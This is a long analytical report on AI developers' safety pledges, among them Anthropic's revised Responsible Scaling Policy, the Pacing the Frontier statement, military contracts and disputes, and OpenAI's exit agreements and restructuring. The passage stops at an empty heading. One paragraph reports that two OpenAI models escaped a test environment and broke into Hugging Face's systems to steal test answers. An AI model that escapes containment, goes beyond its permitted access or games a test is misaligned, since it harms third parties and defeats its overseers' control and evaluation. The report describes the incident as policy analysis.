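Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, including software that blocks dangerous answers. It had planned to require protection against theft of model weights by hostile governments for more capable models, but this became an industry recommendation. So did most of the other steps it would once have had to take before moving to more capable models.

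Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, in two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it has matched them.

Anthropic's duty to delay does not apply when a competitor is close behind and careless. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of being able to show strong safeguards. All four would be able to do so only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic would have no duty to delay the other 76 per cent of the time, even though most of its competitors would probably be behaving well.

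Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some cases. The goals are not binding. Anthropic also sets them itself and judges its own progress, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

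Anthropic (2026) gave the company's reasons. If one careful developer stops and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research or influence policy. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had imagined for later models might also be impossible for one company to build. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments to act, but its tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Meanwhile, the US government had become less interested in safety rules.

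Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. They also show that the promise had always been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version, from October 2024, extended this to any case in which a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Most readers thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

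Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to view it more favourably, because they thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps new rules, while a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will probably attract much less attention. They think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

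The experts on the Safety Index panel were harsher and accused the industry of moving the goalposts. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now planned to release models even when this was "demonstrably unsafe". His claim goes further than Anthropic's text, which lets the company proceed on the ground that rivals pose similar risks, but only if its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve.

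The old commitment changed Anthropic's practices while the burden of complying was manageable. Anthropic says it led the company to build the software that blocks help with biological weapons, which it switched on for its most capable models in May 2025. By its own account, Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to decide whether to pause alone and fall behind. The soy traders similarly left their moratorium when it was about to become expensive.

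Since then Anthropic has softened the wording but has not restored the promise. In April 2026 it added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and called this a clarification (Anthropic's page on the policy records each change). In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July and still current in early December, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. That version also narrows the threshold, which Anthropic will not count as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes slow it enough to keep overall progress steady.

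### The other developers' conditions

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had qualified their own pledges a year before Anthropic's rewrite. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described the security measures in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if other developers adopted them too. That April OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

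Meta said in its first framework, also from February 2025, that it would stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level if it could not reduce the danger. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a comparable model from another company could put Meta's below the threshold. The Safety Index lists all four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as having weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

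Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. The dates suggest that the companies influenced one another, since Anthropic had widened its escape clause before Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote theirs. All three companies were worried about being the only one to hold back.

In July 2026, during an internal trial, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, at which the company has pledged to halt development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm that it had. It shut down the unreleased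 model involved, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Outsiders could not tell whether the framework played any part in the pause.

### Pacing the Frontier

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The short statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing all frontier AI development. These tools would have to let each developer verify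 that the others were slowing down.

The 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, whereas the staff protests against military contracts or facial recognition set employees against their managers. Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now.

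This condition makes the demand much easier to sign, for the same reason that Trazzi's was easy to accept. It also gives developers a respectable reason to do nothing until governments act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed and commented that developers should start designing such arrangements voluntarily. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the legislators who had written three state AI safety laws likewise called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework at once.

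On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). His essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the whole frontier.

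The announcement undercuts the claim that no developer can hold back alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. They would probably have fallen if investors had expected customers to punish the delay, although a single day's share price is weak evidence. The pause is also less restrictive than the 2023 commitment could have been, because it applies only to general release, whereas the commitment also covered training, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

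Outside pressure may have contributed to the announcement. Nolan notes that the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally, had grown more critical of the company. But the announcement also followed a summer of security incidents, government restrictions on some of Anthropic's models and the prospect of new federal laws, any of which could explain it.

### Did the coming laws produce the frameworks?

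A sceptic could say that public pressure had little to do with the frameworks, because the companies knew laws would soon require them. The order of events provides a partial test of this claim.

| Date | Frameworks | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | Anthropic and then OpenAI publish frameworks | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| February 2024 | | A California senator introduces a bill that would require safety plans |
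| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes a framework; 16 companies sign the Seoul commitments | |
| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes the bill |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish frameworks or drafts | |
| August 2025 | | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| September 2025 | | California's governor signs a narrower law |
| December 2025 | | New York's governor signs a similar law |
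| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause commitment | |

A publicized voluntary deadline explains the timing of the frameworks better than any particular law does. The first frameworks came before any of the American laws, while the content of the EU's rules was still uncertain. The second group came after the California veto and before the law that replaced it. Four companies published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul.

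The more general threat of regulation is harder to rule out. Governments had organised the White House and Seoul commitments, and the companies had agreed to the White House ones only until laws on the same subjects took effect. As in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's account, the companies may have been volunteering enough to make a law seem less urgent. If so, it did not work, because legislators used the frameworks as a model. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules, and Anthropic lists this among its policy's successes. Neither source is neutral, but the laws do require large developers to write the kind of document that Anthropic had invented.

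The legal explanation fits the later frameworks better. The Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. Mistral is an exception. It has to comply with the EU's rules and signed in Seoul, but it still had no full public framework in June 2026. The EU requires developers to show their frameworks to regulators but does not always require them to publish them.

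The laws did not preserve the pause commitments and may have weakened them. California's law holds a large developer to its own framework but lets the developer decide what the framework promises. A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their conditions before the law passed. Anthropic also wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so it can change its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

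Congress is considering whether the government should be able to slow AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills under discussion in December 2026, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. Most of the Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

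## Military contracts: Google's employees in 2018 and ChatGPT's users in 2026

Safety frameworks mostly cover what a developer builds and releases. Developers also limit what customers may do with their models, and the US military has pressed several of them to loosen those limits. Google's employees objected to the company's Pentagon contract in 2018, and ChatGPT's users objected to OpenAI's in 2026. Google gave up its contract, while OpenAI kept its own but reworded it.

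### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon had far more drone video than its analysts could watch, so it set up Project Maven, which uses machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in the footage. Google joined that September without telling most of its staff, and the press reported its role in March 2018. The company said the software only flagged images for people to review.

More than 4,000 employees, about 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI Principles, which ruled out weapons and surveillance that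 violated "internationally accepted norms". He said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

The employees therefore got most of what they had asked for, and the principles seem to have affected at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

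Google gave up little immediate revenue by conceding. The Maven contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, although managers hoped it would lead to much more. Machine learning engineers would have been expensive to replace because every large technology company was trying to hire them. The staff also knew about the contract, while customers who had never heard of it could not have boycotted it.

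The project continued after Google withdrew, with Palantir, a data analytics company, taking over much of the work. The Online Citizen's *Claude stays No. 1 on US App Store* describes Palantir's Maven platform as combining satellite data with intelligence reports, which commercial AI models can then analyse. The employees changed which company did the work, much as IBM, Amazon and Microsoft left police facial recognition to other vendors.

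### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of AI uses it had promised to avoid. Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law but do not rule out any particular use.

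By then Google's employees had much less power over the company. Its parent, Alphabet, had cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and the market for software engineers had weakened. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A month later nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military work, but it did not. Leading AI researchers could still command enormous salaries, but most people who sign such letters are easier to replace.

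Resigning also achieved less, because fewer AI developers stayed out of military work. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until early 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Later that year Meta opened its models to US defence agencies, and Anthropic began to offer Claude to them through Palantir. The contracts had grown too. In December 2022 the Pentagon made Google one of four suppliers that could share up to $9 billion of cloud work. The war in Ukraine and rivalry with China had also made defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley.

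Google's employees in 2018 had no contract that could hold the company to its promise once their own position weakened. Unlike the Bangladeshi unions, which could take a brand to arbitration, they had no recourse when Google dropped its pledge by editing a web page. Investors have done no better. A 2026 proposal on Alphabet's government contracts won 6 per cent of the vote.

### Anthropic's refusal

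In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes. Anthropic was for some time the only one of the four approved to work on classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*. Anthropic's terms allowed most military work but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

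Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept it. Hegseth threatened to commandeer Anthropic's technology under the Defense Production Act and to label the company a supply chain risk, a term officials normally apply to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the military can't do without Claude and the second that Claude is too dangerous to use.

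Amodei refused on 26 February, arguing that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violated Americans' rights. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

Within hours, OpenAI agreed to take Anthropic's place. The deal also came hours after an OpenAI staff meeting, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). Sam Altman had told employees in a memo that he shared Amodei's limits. Several hundred Google employees and dozens at OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting those limits. Google and xAI soon reached agreements for classified work too.

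### Counting the customers who left

Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before, a rise of 295 per cent, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Over four days, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month.

Sensor Tower published percentages without the underlying numbers, so we can't tell how many people left. Uninstalling the app also doesn't cancel a subscription. The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier, and worldwide daily use rose by 3 per cent that Monday.

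Claude reached the top of Apple's US app store on the Saturday, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude's rise had also begun before the dispute. Lee reports that it ranked 124th on 28 January, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that it had been in the top ten since Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February. On 22 February, however, Sensor Tower ranked it more than 20 places below its peak, so the sources differ on how much of the rise came in the last week.

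The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, was also older than the Pentagon deal. Attack of the Fanboy, a games site, describes its organisers as dozens of left-leaning people in their teens and twenties who started it in late January. According to Futurism, their grievances included a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) and the US immigration agency's use of a ChatGPT-based recruitment tool. QuitGPT promised to stop promoting the boycott when OpenAI's executives committed to end all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's super PAC, so OpenAI could not have met its demand by changing a military contract.

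The only public count of people who joined the boycott comes from QuitGPT. Farrant (2026) reported its claim of 1.5 million on 2 March. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reported a later claim of 2.5 million, and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported one of four million. These totals include people who cancelled, signed up on the website or shared a post. Even four million would be less than half of 1 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the time.

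Cancelled subscriptions matter more to OpenAI than pledges, and the evidence on them is poor. MediaPost reports that 1.5 million of the 2.5 million had cancelled paid subscriptions, but this is the same number that QuitGPT had given days earlier for every kind of action together. If it were right, and each person had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. About 417,000 cancellations lasting a full year would have cancelled out that revenue:

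$100,000,000 / ($20 × 12) ≈ 417,000.

So a boycott by a tiny share of ChatGPT's users could in principle have made the contract unprofitable, if those users were paying customers and stayed away. OpenAI probably also valued the contract for the government business that might follow.

The losses do not seem to have lasted. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) still reports more than a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June. A Chinese report on the same Sensor Tower data, 凤凰网科技's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), puts ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users at 46.4 per cent at the end of May, Gemini's at 27.7 per cent and Claude's at 10.3 per cent. ChatGPT's share was above 50 per cent until January, so it may have started to slip before the Pentagon deal. People who moved to Gemini were hardly protesting against military work, since Google had also signed with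 the Pentagon. Claude kept many of its new users and had 245 million a month by then, but nobody has separated those who came because of the dispute from those who just liked the product.

### What OpenAI changed in three days

OpenAI first published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February, quoting part of the contract. On 2 March, after Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the deal, the company added two clauses.

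| Subject | Contract terms published on 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged |
| Surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | No exclusion | OpenAI says that they would need a new agreement |
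| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |

The reference to purchased data closed a gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that the first version named only "private information", which left out the location records and browsing histories that data brokers sell. Axios also reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording.

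Critics objected that the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Intelligence agencies have long described messages from Americans that they collect while watching foreigners as incidental, and could do so again. The exclusion of the NSA appears in OpenAI's summary but not in the clauses it quoted. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, when it gave these assurances. The same person has often led both Cyber Command and the NSA.

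OpenAI ties many of its limits to existing law, and in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, Field disputes Altman's account of what that law forbids. The weapons clause has a similar weakness, because it applies only where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that its contract locks in the laws and policies in force when it signed, and that it runs its models only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It also keeps control of its safety software. These protections are stronger than the clauses alone, but *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, an Intercept article of March 2026, objects that the public must take them on trust.

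Altman was probably responding to employees as well as customers. He first admitted in a message to employees that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the head of OpenAI's robotics hardware team resigned over the deal that month. The Pentagon also gave up little by accepting the change. One of its officials told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. The previous summer, OpenAI's users had forced a clearer retreat by objecting to the withdrawal of a model they liked.

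### The documents of September 2026

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of the four developers' contracts, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies had agreed to brief the Pentagon on their newest models and to join it in simulated crises. Under the contracts, models might also be refined for uses that included "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits Anthropic and OpenAI said they had set. An autonomous system need not be a weapon, so the phrase alone doesn't prove that either company broke its word.

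One version of OpenAI's contract describes special models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the text was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. In the version signed on 27 February, the corresponding passage is entirely blacked out, as is a section on oversight of the system.

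That version is also three days older than the clauses of 2 March. OpenAI says that its signed agreement contains its restrictions, but outsiders can't confirm the new wording from the released documents. They also can't check Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial recognition.

### Brockman and the super PAC

OpenAI's staff may have had more influence on Brockman's political spending. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a New York Times report that they gave half and will not give the rest. Brockman wrote to colleagues in June that he felt "terrible" that the group had become a distraction for people at the company. OpenAI employees had meanwhile given more than $200,000 to an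 opposing super PAC.

This comes closer to QuitGPT's demand than anything in the Pentagon contract did. But Brockman said only that he had no plans to donate more "at this time". Leading the Future had already helped defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter AI rules, and had become unpopular with Democratic campaign staff and the press. Brockman himself attributed the decision to his colleagues, though he was writing to them and had reason to say so.

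### When the state penalises restraint

In the earlier cases, the prospect of government action mostly pushed companies towards restraint, but here the government punished a company for it. Under Baron and Diermeier's rule, the Pentagon acted like a campaigner making an unusually large threat. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth at most $200 million by refusing, but it says the label cost it billions of dollars in other business.

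Anthropic could afford to refuse because investors had recently valued it at $380 billion and new users were signing up in record numbers. It was still able to sell shares to the public in November. Refusing would have been much harder for a smaller developer, or one that depended on government work. Law firms have since warned customers of the risk, too. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports attorneys' advice that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

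The government has a serious argument. A military that depends on a supplier's model may not want the supplier to decide, during an operation, which orders the model will carry out. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a critic of the Pentagon's deals, also worries about private companies making decisions in war that belong to the state. But this argument supports choosing another supplier, which the Pentagon was always free to do, much more than it supports forbidding military contractors to buy from Anthropic for any purpose.

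The courts have split roughly along those lines. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after supposedly finding it dangerous. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

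Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and it rejected the claim of retaliation. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it.

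The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, voiced alarm about the ruling (*Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

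The government objected to limits on its own use of a model, the limits that Google's employees won in 2018 and that many of ChatGPT's departing users wanted. The case does not show that it punishes every kind of caution, since in September the same administration asked developers to commit to internal controls and independent audits. But campaigners who win a promise to limit government use now have to expect that the government may punish the company for keeping it.

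## OpenAI's exit agreements and its plan to end nonprofit control

The federal government punished Anthropic for limiting how the military could use its models. State officials pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction after it proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. Before that, former employees and a reporter had forced OpenAI to make a smaller change, to its exit agreements, in six days.

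### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests over time, so employees who leave would normally keep their vested equity. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

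At least one person had refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that spring, gave up a stake he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published leaked documents. Business Insider's *documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured departing employees over equity* (2024) reports that the wording had been standard since 2019 and that OpenAI had given departing employees seven-day deadlines to sign. On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of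 them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

By Baron and Diermeier's rule, OpenAI had little to lose by conceding. It lost no money, since it had never cancelled anyone's equity, and it had little left to keep quiet once the story was out. Refusing would have made recruitment more expensive. If a recruit is offered $2 million in equity and sees a 5 per cent chance of losing it in a dispute when they leave, the offer is worth $100,000 less to them. A company that hires 500 such people a year would need another $50 million to make up the difference. These numbers are invented, but any company that pays in equity has this problem if its staff doubt they can keep it.

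The promise was also easy to check, because every former employee had a copy of the agreement and knew whether a release had arrived. Anyone OpenAI left out could have told a reporter. Few other promises by AI developers have so many independent witnesses. That July, Anthropic, which had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

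### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because those laws cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve any.

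They asked companies to accept four principles, listed in Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*. Companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They would also allow open criticism that revealed no trade secrets, and would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

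OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle. The last would be a far bigger concession for a company, since employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had offered the press only one specific complaint, about Microsoft's testing of a model, which Microsoft denied at the time. The newsletter suggested that the agreements might explain why the signatories gave so little detail.

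No developer appears to have adopted all four principles. OpenAI did publish its policy on raising concerns that October, and the Future of Life Institute found in its July 2025 index that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published such a policy in full.

### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn and left the nonprofit's board in control. The board used that control to fire Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and it took him back within five days. Investors disliked that such a crisis could happen again.

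On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would own shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

The plan's opponents did not all want the same thing. Public Citizen, a consumer group in Washington, had been writing to California's attorney general since January 2024. It wanted OpenAI to pay for the nonprofit's assets, with the money going to a new charity with no ties to the company, as its *‘Conflicted and Compromised’ OpenAI Nonprofit Cannot Be Allowed to Absorb its Value* explains. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Markup (2025) that the nonprofit's control alone was worth at least $30 billion.

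A coalition of California charities, foundations and labour groups, later known as EyesOnOpenAI, petitioned Attorney General Rob Bonta on 9 April 2025 to halt the plan. According to Fortune, the coalition was mainly concerned with whether the nonprofit would get a fair price. Two weeks later, former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofits published an open letter to Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, under the name Not For Private Gain (2025). They argued that selling control at any price would defeat the nonprofit's purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it.

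On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Ten days later its lawyers told Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the charities' petition contained "serious misconceptions". The company still intended to remove the caps on investors' profits, which was very important for raising money.

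### Campaigners and attorneys general

Ordinary citizens generally cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose. That is the job of the state attorney general, who in Delaware represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. The campaigners could therefore write letters and talk to the press, but only Bonta and Jennings could block the deal.

The official reviews began before the April letters. Jennings opened hers on 9 October 2024 in reaction to news reports, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and Bonta's office was making inquiries by January. Public Citizen's earlier letters may have helped start the Californian review.

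Accounts of why OpenAI retreated differ. Jennings's office says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition calls itself one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation, and so behind the retreat, in *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's own announcement mentioned both influences.

The attorneys general had the much stronger threat, because they could seriously damage OpenAI just by delaying it. SoftBank, the Japanese investor, had agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI but could cut that to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could therefore have cost it $20 billion. Obsolete, a newsletter that obtained the May letter to Bonta, concluded that OpenAI most feared anything that slowed its fundraising.

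The campaigners probably had more influence on the settlement's terms than on OpenAI's decision to drop its plan. The final settlement focuses on control over safety, which was Not For Private Gain's concern, and does not meet Public Citizen's demand for a new charity. This only suggests that the campaigners influenced the terms, since a lawyer defending a charity with OpenAI's mission could have focused on safety without their help.

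### What the nonprofit kept

The settlement consists of a memorandum that Bonta and OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025 and a statement from Jennings the next day that she did not object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and compares the result with the original plan.

| | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
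| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond its shareholder's vote | Safety decisions and the choice of directors |
| Does it govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

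The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee holds the power over safety. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. On safety matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but may not serve as a director.

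The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also lets Bonta monitor the arrangement. Senior executives must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. He can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

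OpenAI therefore can't drop these promises as easily as Google dropped its weapons pledge, but campaigners have no way to enforce them. If a future attorney general loses interest, the former employees and charities will have to start persuading again.

Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. The campaign therefore mostly prevented a loss relative to the company's 2024 structure, though it won a great deal relative to the December plan.

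### What critics say it lost

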